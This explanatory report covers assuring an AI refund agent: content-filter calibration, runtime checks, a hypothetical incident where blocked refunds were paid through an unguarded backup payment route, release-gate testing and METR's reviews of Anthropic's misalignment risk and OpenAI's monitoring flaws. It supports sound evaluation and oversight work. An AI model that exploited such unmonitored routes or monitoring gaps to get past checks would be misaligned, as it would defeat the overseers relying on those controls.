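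A common wrapper solves only part of this problem. *OpenAI Moderation*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes a wrapper that returns filter results in the same four fields: whether the content is valid, a score, the categories and the raw response. For OpenAI's filter, the wrapper rejects content if OpenAI flagged it or if any category scores above 0.5, a limit the user can change. The wrapper could therefore reject a message that OpenAI's filter did not flag.

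Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, had to reconcile the categories of 13 filters to test them on four languages used in Singapore. They counted "harassment" as "insults", for example, and left out categories with no counterpart, such as attempts to override a model's instructions. They acknowledge that the matching is imprecise. Many filters didn't report results by category, so the main comparison was of whether each filter flagged a text for any reason.

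The 13 filters' average F1 scores ranged from 21.5 to 82.3 out of 100. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful texts that are flagged. Because 76.6% of the test texts were harmful, a filter that flagged everything would score about 87, higher than any of the 13. The scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing a filter that can block customers.

Counting false alarms and misses separately is more useful. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) did this on seven benchmarks with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Both are small, older models, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current systems. Models built as filters raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harmful content outside their documented categories.

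*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a filter that can adapt to new categories after training. This could reduce the need to match categories by hand if everyone gives the filter the same definitions.

None of the three providers' harm categories covers an unauthorised refund. Microsoft has a separate check for tool calls that don't fit the user's request, but a late refund is what the customer requested. A rule that compares two dates serves the retailer better for this risk.

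### Scores that do not mean what they seem to

A filter is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the items to which it gives a score of 0.9 are harmful. Hu found that all six general-purpose models in the study were overconfident. A simple correction reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It adjusts each score p using a constant T, fitted separately for each model:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = (1/T) × log(p / (1 − p))

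With T = 3, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82, while 0.5 stays the same. The correction therefore changes no decisions if the cut-off is 0.5, as it was in Hu's study. But a company that blocks items scoring above 0.9 would stop blocking one that used to score 0.99. The same could happen even if the company changes nothing, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its filter and warns that rules based on scores may need recalibration. A threshold is therefore meaningful only for a specific filter version and correction, if any.

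Whether a filter is suitable for automatic blocking also depends on how common harmful content is. On Hu's balanced test, GPT-4.1-mini flagged 5.7% of harmless items and missed 24.9% of harmful ones, so about 93% of its flags were correct. If only 1% of 10,000 customer messages were harmful, the same error rates would lead it to flag 75 harmful messages and 564 harmless ones, so only about 12% of its flags would be correct. A filter that seemed accurate enough in the test to block messages automatically might be suitable only for choosing messages for staff to review.

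Accuracy also varies by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) measures it with AUPRC, which summarises the trade-off between false alarms and misses across all thresholds (maximum 1). The values range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, so the wrapper's single limit of 0.5 is unlikely to suit all 13 categories. Choosing the most accurate filter does not guarantee usable scores either. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that two of the strongest filters it tested, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, gave less reliable confidence estimates.

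### Late, conflicting and missing answers

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that holds back each part of a reply until the filter has scanned it, which slows the reply. An asynchronous filter avoids this delay by letting text through while it scans, but Microsoft warns that users may then see harmful text before the filter reports it. With OpenAI's built-in moderation, the scores for a streamed reply arrive only after the model has finished writing.

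A company may accept this risk for text, but a refund is hard to recover once paid. The policy program must therefore finish its check before the refund tool runs, even if other filters scan the conversation more slowly.

Two tools may also give opposite orders, for instance if the date rule allows a refund that a fraud filter would block. The retailer can avoid this by letting only the policy program issue orders and treating every other result as a signal. OpenAI similarly advises customers to treat its scores as input to their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

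The policy program still needs a rule for conflicting signals. Letting the strictest signal win is easy to apply, but a filter that flags most harmless messages would then block most customers. Because the date rule is exact, the retailer could let it block a refund on its own and use a filter's score only to send cases to staff. The decision record should include both signals so that a reviewer can later count how often they conflict and check which was right.

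An unavailable filter may give no signal. When OpenAI's moderation can't finish, it returns an error instead of scores, and software that looks only for the value "flagged" may treat the message as safe. A low score can also mean that the filter didn't check the content. For example, OpenAI's filter doesn't check images for harassment, so it gives a photograph sent without text a harassment score of 0. A separate field lists the types of input each score covers, and a monitor has to read that field to distinguish "harmless" from "not checked".

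The retailer has to decide in advance whether the agent should continue without the check ("fail open") or stop ("fail closed") when the policy program doesn't answer. Since a customer can usually wait a day for a refund, the retailer can hold requests for staff if the program doesn't answer within two seconds. The check should include this time limit and the fallback, and the monitor should count timeouts separately from policy blocks. Otherwise, an outage would look like a sudden increase in forbidden refund requests.

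### Safety certificates that travel with a machine

Engineers of vehicles and industrial machines have a similar problem, because parts from different makers may not interact until they are in operation. *DEIS* (Armengaud, Macher and colleagues, 2017) describes a European research project of the same name that developed a "digital dependability identity" for each component. This is a machine-readable model containing the component's safety requirements, the argument that it meets them, and the supporting evidence. The model stays with the component throughout its life, and other machines can evaluate it in the field.

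Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2015), in *WAP*, had already presented an early form called a conditional safety certificate. Safety experts issue it before use, but its guarantees hold only if other components meet specified demands and yes-or-no checks succeed during operation. Their example is a tractor whose speed and steering an attached implement can control. Tractors, implements and other devices can be combined in too many ways to analyse each combination beforehand, so the machines have to evaluate one another's certificates when they connect. Schneider and colleagues say the certificates were not yet mature.

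They also propose a common format into which companies could convert their existing safety models, such as fault trees. Each company could then keep its own analysis tools.

Such a certificate could guarantee that the refund tool pays no refund after the return period, provided that the order database supplies the purchase date and every payment request goes through the policy program. During operation, software would check that the database had answered and that the policy's digest matched the expected value.

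The Simplex architecture, another established idea, protects a complex controller with a simple, verified one. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) traces its use in robotics and in ASTM F3269, a standard for drones. In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) applied run-time protection to a team of surveillance robots and reported that the robots stayed safe in simulation even with untrusted components. The policy program has a similar role for the refund agent.

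*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* argues that a protective layer in software is exposed to the same attacks as the rest of the system, so it places its final safeguard outside the digital part. The retailer can't do exactly that, but it could ask the payment company to refuse refunds on orders above a certain age. This limit would still apply if the retailer's own software failed.

The analogy works for the refund tool because the tool is ordinary code with a narrow job, but it fails for the language model. Nobody can give a comparable guarantee for everything the model might write, and the provider may change the model without changing its name, which would make the certificate outdated. Sensors also can't check some conditions, such as whether a customer is telling the truth about a delivery.

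A safe fallback is also harder to define for the agent than for a ground vehicle, which can often stop. If the agent refuses every refund, it breaks the retailer's policy towards customers who are entitled to one. The nearest equivalent to stopping is passing the case to staff, which works only while enough staff are available.

Even for machines, these certificates cover only conditions that engineers listed in advance, which Armengaud and colleagues call "known unknowns". To handle an unlisted danger, software would have to revise the hazard analysis and safety goals during operation, which they described in 2017 as "today hardly conceivable". For the refund agent too, people have to revise the analysis when an incident reveals something missing from it.

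### A blocked refund that went through

At 14:02, a customer asks for a refund on an order whose return period ended 42 days ago, and the model requests the payment.

| Time | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Decision | Block, 42 days late |
| 14:02:10 | Control | The refund tool received the order |
| 14:02:11 | Execution | Suppressed |
| 14:02:41 | None | Another route pays the refund |
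| 02:00 the next day | Effect | The ledger shows a full refund at 14:02:41 |

The retailer's engineers had set up a backup connection to the payment company for outages long before they added the policy program. The code that passes messages between the model and the tool treated the blocked request as an outage and sent it again through the backup, which the policy program doesn't cover.

The first three records are accurate, and a dashboard that counts blocks would count this case as a success. The backup request isn't an `issue_refund` span, so a monitor that counts those spans would also miss the payment, which appears only in the ledger.

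The program that reads the ledger has to search by order number, because the suppressed request has no transaction number. At 14:02:20 the program would have correctly recorded no payment, so each effect record needs the time of the observation, and the program should check again after the last possible retry.

*AIREP* describes checks that establish whether each execution has an effect record and how independent the observer was. The retailer has to add its own rule to open an incident when a payment follows a block. It then searches the previous month and finds that 9 of 60 blocked refunds were paid through the backup.

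| Item | Before the incident | After the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Risk entry | One cause: the model requests a forbidden refund | Second cause: a payment route bypasses the policy program |
| Treatment | The policy program blocks late refunds | Both routes go through the program, and the payment company refuses refunds on old orders |
| List of parts | One payment connection | Both connections, which changes the agent's identifier |
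| Refund test | Includes only the refund tool and counts its calls | Includes both routes and counts payments in a test ledger |
| Live threshold | A monthly limit on unauthorised refunds, counted from tool calls | The same limit, counted from the ledger, plus a limit of zero payments after a block |
| Test threshold | At most 1% | At most 1% |

The last row stays the same because the retailer based the 1% limit on how often staff made unauthorised refunds in the same cases, and the incident doesn't change that comparison. A tighter limit might not have prevented these refunds, because the old test had no backup connection and a version could have scored 0% on it and still paid them.

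A limit of zero is reasonable for the payment connections because the code that chooses between them is ordinary software, but it would be impractical for the model's own behaviour, since no number of test conversations can prove that a failure never happens. The engineer can test the payment connections by sending a blocked request through each route, repeating the test with a simulated outage, and checking the ledger each time. She also has to rerun the refund test because its scoring code and the list of parts have changed.

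Software can open the new item in the risk register and fill in the order, the agent's version and the link to the refund risk, much as the software by Cilla Ugarte and colleagues does after a failed check. The risk's owner still has to judge how likely the problem is and decide when to close the item. Switching off the backup stops the payments for now, but the item should stay open until both routes pass the new test, because somebody will want the backup again at the next outage.

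## Checking the evidence and the tools independently

Suppose the retailer buys a new release gate from a second vendor, and its insurer asks for evidence that unauthorised refunds stay within the 1% limit. The new gate has to interpret each of the retailer's records the same way as the old tools do, which the retailer can test with a set of files. The insurer wants to know whether the refund test was run as described and was fair, which checking the records' format can't show.

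### Testing a second tool

The retailer can try out the new gate in five steps:

1. Validate the files that each tool writes against the shared schema.
2. Export a record from the old tool, import it into the new one, export it again and compare the two files.
3. Give both tools the same records, with agreed decisions, and compare what they decide.
4. Damage some records on purpose and see whether the new gate notices.
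5. Repeat all of this whenever a tool, a converter or the schema changes.

Validation catches missing and misspelled fields, but NIST's schema also accepted the credit-scoring result that compared the wrong groups of people.

The export test finds fields that a converter drops, but it can miss errors that cancel out. If a converter reverses "lower is better" on import and again on export, the two files match even though the new gate treats 3% as better than 1%. The test can also miss a custom property that a tool preserves but never applies.

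Comparing decisions is more informative if the retailer picks records close to the limit. Two are enough to tell apart the three decision rules that a gate might use for "at most 1%":

| Gate's rule | 4 failures in 1,000 | 5 failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share | Pass | Pass |
| Upper end, one-sided 95% interval | Pass | Fail |
| Upper end, two-sided 95% interval | Fail | Fail |

Old records chosen at random might not reveal the difference. In a test of 1,000 cases, the first two rules give different results only if the agent fails between 5 and 10 times. If every earlier version failed fewer than 5 times or more than 10, the two gates would give the same results on the retailer's whole history but could still differ on the next release.

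The damaged records should repeat mistakes that real tools make.

| Fault | Correct response | What a careless gate does |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the score | Hold the release and report a missing result | Reads the missing score as 0 and passes it |
| Change one character in the system identifier | Hold | Passes, because it looks only at the score |
| Mark one required check as "not run" | Hold | Counts only the checks that ran |
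| Change a failure to a pass but keep the old signature | Hold | Passes, because it never verifies the signature |
| Write the limit twice, as 0.01 and then 0.1 | Reject the file | Uses whichever value its software happens to keep |

The last fault is possible because, when a name is repeated in a JSON file, some programs keep the first value and others keep the last. Two gates could therefore read the same signed bytes, verify the same signature and apply limits that differ by a factor of ten. *AIREP*, the protocol for recording single decisions, requires software to reject such a file before interpreting its contents.

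### Files that are valid but cannot run

Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, has a module for testing AI features. The module's file formats are public so that other tools can use them. Drupal's *The portable JSON Schemas* distinguishes a "schema-valid" file, which passes validation, from a "runner-executable" file, for which a particular tool can fetch every input, run every check and write a score.

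Drupal's own module can run only some of the checks that its schemas allow. It skips any check that has to run a command, because it has no sandbox to run it in. Suppose the retailer writes a valid file with two checks, one for a polite tone and one that runs a script to compare refunds with the test ledger. The module would check the tone but skip the refund comparison.

Drupal defends this as a feature because if a format could express only what existing tools can do, nobody could write a file that gives someone a reason to build a missing tool. That is a good argument for a format, but each tool should then come with a published list of the checks it can run, so that the retailer knows in advance which checks a release gate will lack.

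Whether a file is valid can also depend on where it is checked. A Drupal site accepts extra kinds of check if the module that defines them is installed, but a site without it rejects the same file as a typing error. A file can also pass validation when it refers to a scoring guide that doesn't exist, because the schema tests only the form of the reference.

The project keeps one folder of example files that must pass validation and another of files that must fail, and tests them all after every change to the code. The retailer could keep its damaged records the same way.

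### What independent implementations found

If one developer writes two programs from the same specification, both may contain the same misunderstanding. *AIREP* has verifiers in Python and JavaScript, but its developer doesn't count their agreement as independent evidence.

Emek Can Doğru, an outsider, wrote a program that produces records under an early version of the specification and showed that it allowed more than one reading of which bytes to sign and how to encode the signature. The official verifiers accepted Doğru's output at the first attempt but rejected records that followed the other plausible readings. Another outsider could therefore have followed the specification and still produced signatures that the verifiers rejected. The next version already specified the exact bytes, so the finding confirmed a problem that the project had corrected.

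Joel Hillier wrote the outside verifier that matched 17 of 18 expected answers for the newer version. The remaining case involved a signing key that its owner had revoked. The answer sheet listed the signature check as passed, but Hillier's program stopped when it found the revocation and reported the check as not evaluated. A dashboard that counted passed signatures would give different totals depending on which result it used, so a specification has to define such intermediate results as well as the final verdict.

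The project won't call a release stable until an outside producer and an outside verifier have worked together on the same frozen version, which these two did not. Few formats in this field have such a clear requirement, and it would be sensible for any of them.

### Joint tests

Comparing institutes is harder than comparing programs because institute staff also make choices. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first best-practice guide. The guide covers how to choose benchmarks, how to draw out a model's full ability, what to log, and how to keep evaluations comparable by matching model settings and scoring criteria.

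AISI expects the guide to make results easier to compare but reports no scores from institutes that followed it. Agreement on a method is useful, but it doesn't show that two institutes would get the same scores. A direct test would give each institute the same written instructions and the same model, let each set up its own harness, and compare the results case by case.

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published results from running their internal safety tests on each other's released models. Neither company had a reason to overstate the safety of the other's models, although the two were competitors. Because each company used its own tests, the results can't show whether two testers would agree if they ran the same test.

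### Why companies withhold evidence

The retailer and its model provider have reasons to keep private some of the evidence the insurer needs. The provider's hidden instructions and serving software are trade secrets, and the live logs contain customers' messages. If the refund test cases became public, customers could learn which excuses work, and developers could train models on the cases.

The UK government's roadmap for third-party assurance lists four obstacles: the unclear quality of assurance services, a shortage of skills, poor access to information, and too little support for new testing methods. According to techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation Launches Trusted third-party AI Assurance roadmap* (2025), a summary by an industry association, companies may refuse access because of commercial confidentiality or because they don't realise how risky their systems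 are. Companies that don't know what an assessor needs may also fear giving away too much and weakening their security. The government plans to work with industry to map what different services require, from full access to a system's internals to a few documents.

The other obstacles make it harder to trust the assessors who get access. They need a mix of technical, legal and ethical knowledge that no established training route provides, so firms train their own staff. The law firm Burges Salmon adds that the UK Accreditation Service has not accredited the existing certifications for AI assurance. The insurer therefore has no simple way to check an assessor's competence.

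Using the retailer's own staff would solve the access problem, but Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that internal auditors may have a conflict of interest, while outside auditors may lack important data.

Replacing private data with a digest doesn't hide it well when there are few possible values. Suppose a record contains the SHA-256 digest of a refund amount instead of the amount. If refunds never exceed $500, there are only 50,000 possible amounts in whole cents, and a laptop can compute all their digests in under a second and find the match. *AIREP* warns about such guessable content. Mixing in a secret value before computing the digest prevents the guessing, but then an outsider can't check the digest without the secret.

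### Four ways to check from outside

| Arrangement | What an outsider can check | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | Reports against internal data, code and staff accounts | Whether the company showed everything; later repairs |
| Redacted report | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence that remains | The removed evidence, and sometimes whether anything was removed |
| Sequestered test | How a model scores on cases its developer has never seen | The quality of the hidden cases; the rest of the deployed system |
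| Hardware-backed proof | Which software and files a machine ran | Whether the test was suitable; runs that nobody reported |

In sequestered testing, a host keeps the test cases on its own computers and tests other people's models there. NIST (2026) launched such a programme, AI Technology Evaluation, in July. Data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers submit models. Each side learns how the models perform, and NIST publishes the scores with their uncertainty. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect both data and models under the US government's rules for controlled unclassified information.

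The programme started with results from a single model and three tests, which cover quantum dots, genomic data and events in video. NIST hopes to expand to hundreds of tests in stages, on a timetable that depends on capacity and interest. For now, it warns against expecting similar performance on new data or tasks, and says that a result is not an endorsement.

Keeping test cases secret prevents them from entering training data, but it also prevents outsiders who might find faults from checking them. Outsiders discovered the invalid tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and the events that never fired in GAIA2 because they could open and run those benchmarks. In a sequestered test, only the host and the data provider can find such errors, so they should at least run reference solutions and publish how many failed. Another limitation is that the NIST programme tests models, whereas the retailer's risk depends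 on a prompt, a refund tool and two payment connections.

Hardware-backed proofs address the narrower question of what a machine loaded. As the machine loads its software, a security chip records digests of what is loaded and later signs those digests with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. An outsider compares them with the digests of the approved harness and test files. The retailer could use this to show that the right harness ran on the agreed cases while keeping the text of those cases private.

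For the refund agent, such a proof would have a large gap, because a chip in the retailer's server covers the harness but not the hosted model, which runs on the provider's machines. The provider would need its own chip and would have to link its proof to each answer. The signature would also be valid if the engineer had run the test five times and sent the insurer only the best result. To prevent this, the harness could record each run, before its first case starts, in a log outside the retailer's control. *AIREP* leaves hardware proofs outside its core. Its records can refer to one, but its assurance levels don't depend on it.

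### METR's access to AI companies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed several companies' safety evidence in 2026 under different terms. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relied only on the company's internal report, which included examples omitted from the public version.

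Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave the safeguards less credit. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A member of the public could therefore have reached the same conclusion about the risk while trusting the monitoring too much, which would matter once the models became more capable.

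Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review and did neither. Readers still can't see the examples, because the company had already removed them from its own report. Readers of an unredacted review may therefore still lack some of the reviewer's evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also contains a review by the company's own model, Claude. That review may catch mistakes, but it is hardly independent.

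METR had much more access for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks, interviewed employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but still have to take the estimate largely on trust.

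The same access also changed a detail of the risk assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot in July and August for which OpenAI set stricter terms. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI's offices. The researchers could read internal code and documents, but only on company devices that stayed in the building.

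| Review | What the reviewers saw | What they could say about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, misalignment | The internal risk report | That Anthropic redacted nothing from the review |
| Anthropic, research speed | Internal data and staff interviews | That there were redactions, and whether they affected the conclusions |
| OpenAI, monitoring | Code, documents and some staff | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |

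OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. An assessor who finds a fault should be able to repeat the test, as the retailer's engineer must do with both payment connections.

A company can easily provide a short statement on redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A shared record could have one field for whether anyone removed evidence and another for whether the conclusion depends on that evidence.

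Outside access can also uncover simple mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, that relied partly on a staff survey. It found that the summary had counted one missing answer as a "no", which is much the same error as the converter makes when it turns a missing score into 0. METR also criticised the survey's size and wording. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because evidence from outside the report supported that conclusion.

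METR's own independence has limits. It takes no payment for these reviews, but Scripps News reports that AI companies give it free access to their models, which it needs for its work. This dependence doesn't make its findings wrong, and its criticism of Anthropic suggests it can disagree with a company it relies on. The insurer should still want to know about the arrangement.

### What evaluators should disclose

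The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute wrote ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* for the international network. (ISED is the Canadian government department for innovation and industry.) It asks evaluators to be as open as they safely can, and to publish at least five things:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents
- the method, including the data, the metric and how it is calculated
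- the exact model or system and its settings
- the uncertainty and other limits of the result
- any conflict of interest

Under the guidance on method, an evaluator who used a language model to score the answers should give the model's version and prompt, and report how many of its verdicts people checked. If people scored the answers, the evaluator should publish their instructions. In the refund test, this would mean publishing the scoring script and the instructions given to staff for unclear cases.

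ISED also wants confidence intervals in almost every evaluation. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another model's score of 87 may not indicate a real difference.

Evaluators should withhold dangerous material, methods for defeating safeguards, and test cases that developers could train on. They can still provide artificial examples and describe how they built and checked a hidden dataset. How much to reveal depends on whether the reader is the public, a trusted body such as a regulator, or the developer who has to fix the problem. For the refund test, this might look as follows.

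| Evidence | Public | Insurer's assessor | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, metric, limit and decision rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failures and number of cases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pass or fail for each numbered case, without its text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text of the test cases | A few artificial examples | All, on the retailer's computers | Only failures the provider could fix |
| Live conversations | No | A sample without personal details | No |

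Sharing one result per case, as in the third row, carries little risk and lets outsiders recalculate the score and compare two versions of the agent on the same cases.

ISED suggests publishing only part of a test set and comparing scores on the public and hidden parts. A much better score on the public part would suggest that the developer had trained on it. The hidden part has to be large when failures are rare. Suppose the retailer publishes 800 of its 1,000 cases, and somebody tunes an agent until it fails only 0.4% of those but still fails 2% of unseen cases. The 200 hidden cases would produce four failures on average, but about 9% of the time they would produce at most one, and the two parts would look alike. ISED concludes that only withholding a large share substantially reduces the risk, and says that evaluators still disagree about how much.

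### Who maintains the formats

The retailer's records may have to remain readable for years, so it matters who can change the format and what happens to old files.

| Maintainer | Example | How versions change | How people settle disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | ISO/IEC 24970 for logging | Slowly, through successive drafts | National bodies comment and vote |
| Open community | OpenTelemetry | Often; its AI field names are still in development | Public discussion of issues and proposed changes |
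| Open-source project | Drupal evaluation schemas | Breaking changes wait for a new branch | One named document takes precedence |
| Individual developer | *AIREP* | Each version is frozen, and old records keep their old rules | A public ledger keeps outside results, including disagreements |
| Vendor | OpenAI's content filter | When the company decides | Customers complain or switch supplier |

Standards bodies offer the most stability, and in the EU a standard can have legal effect, but the logging standard was still a draft in September 2026. OpenTelemetry changes faster, and when it renames fields, a monitor can stop working without warning. A vendor can fix a fault very quickly but can just as easily change what a score means.

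Drupal has the most useful rules for everyday work. Once a field has appeared in a tagged release, the maintainers won't rename it, remove it or restrict its values on the same branch. When they plan to drop a field, they name its replacement and keep at least one working example of the old form so developers can test their converters. If two explanations of the format conflict, the document that comes with the schema files takes precedence.

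The project also numbers each scoring guide separately from the schema. A change in the first number, say from 1.0.0 to 2.0.0, means the scoring has changed and nobody should compare old scores with new ones. The engineer's refund check needed a new first number when she started counting late refunds as well as oversized ones. Without the new number, a chart of the scores would have made the agent look suddenly worse.

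*AIREP* goes further and forbids relabeling an old record as a new one. This protects the evidence, but the current release has no migration tool, so an auditor whose records span both versions needs two verifiers. The project also depends heavily on one person.

People will also dispute the contents of a record. In the *Every Eval Ever* collection, a correction is a new record linked to the old one. Similarly, after Anthropic planned changes to its February report, METR published both its original review of the report and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. If the insurer's assessor finds a fault in the refund test, the retailer should keep the original result beside the corrected one.

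Whichever format it chooses, the retailer should store a copy of the exact schema version with its records, because a link to the latest version may lead to different rules next year. It should also keep its own test files and the agreed decision for each, so that if a vendor's update turns a "hold" into a "release", the retailer can show which change caused it.
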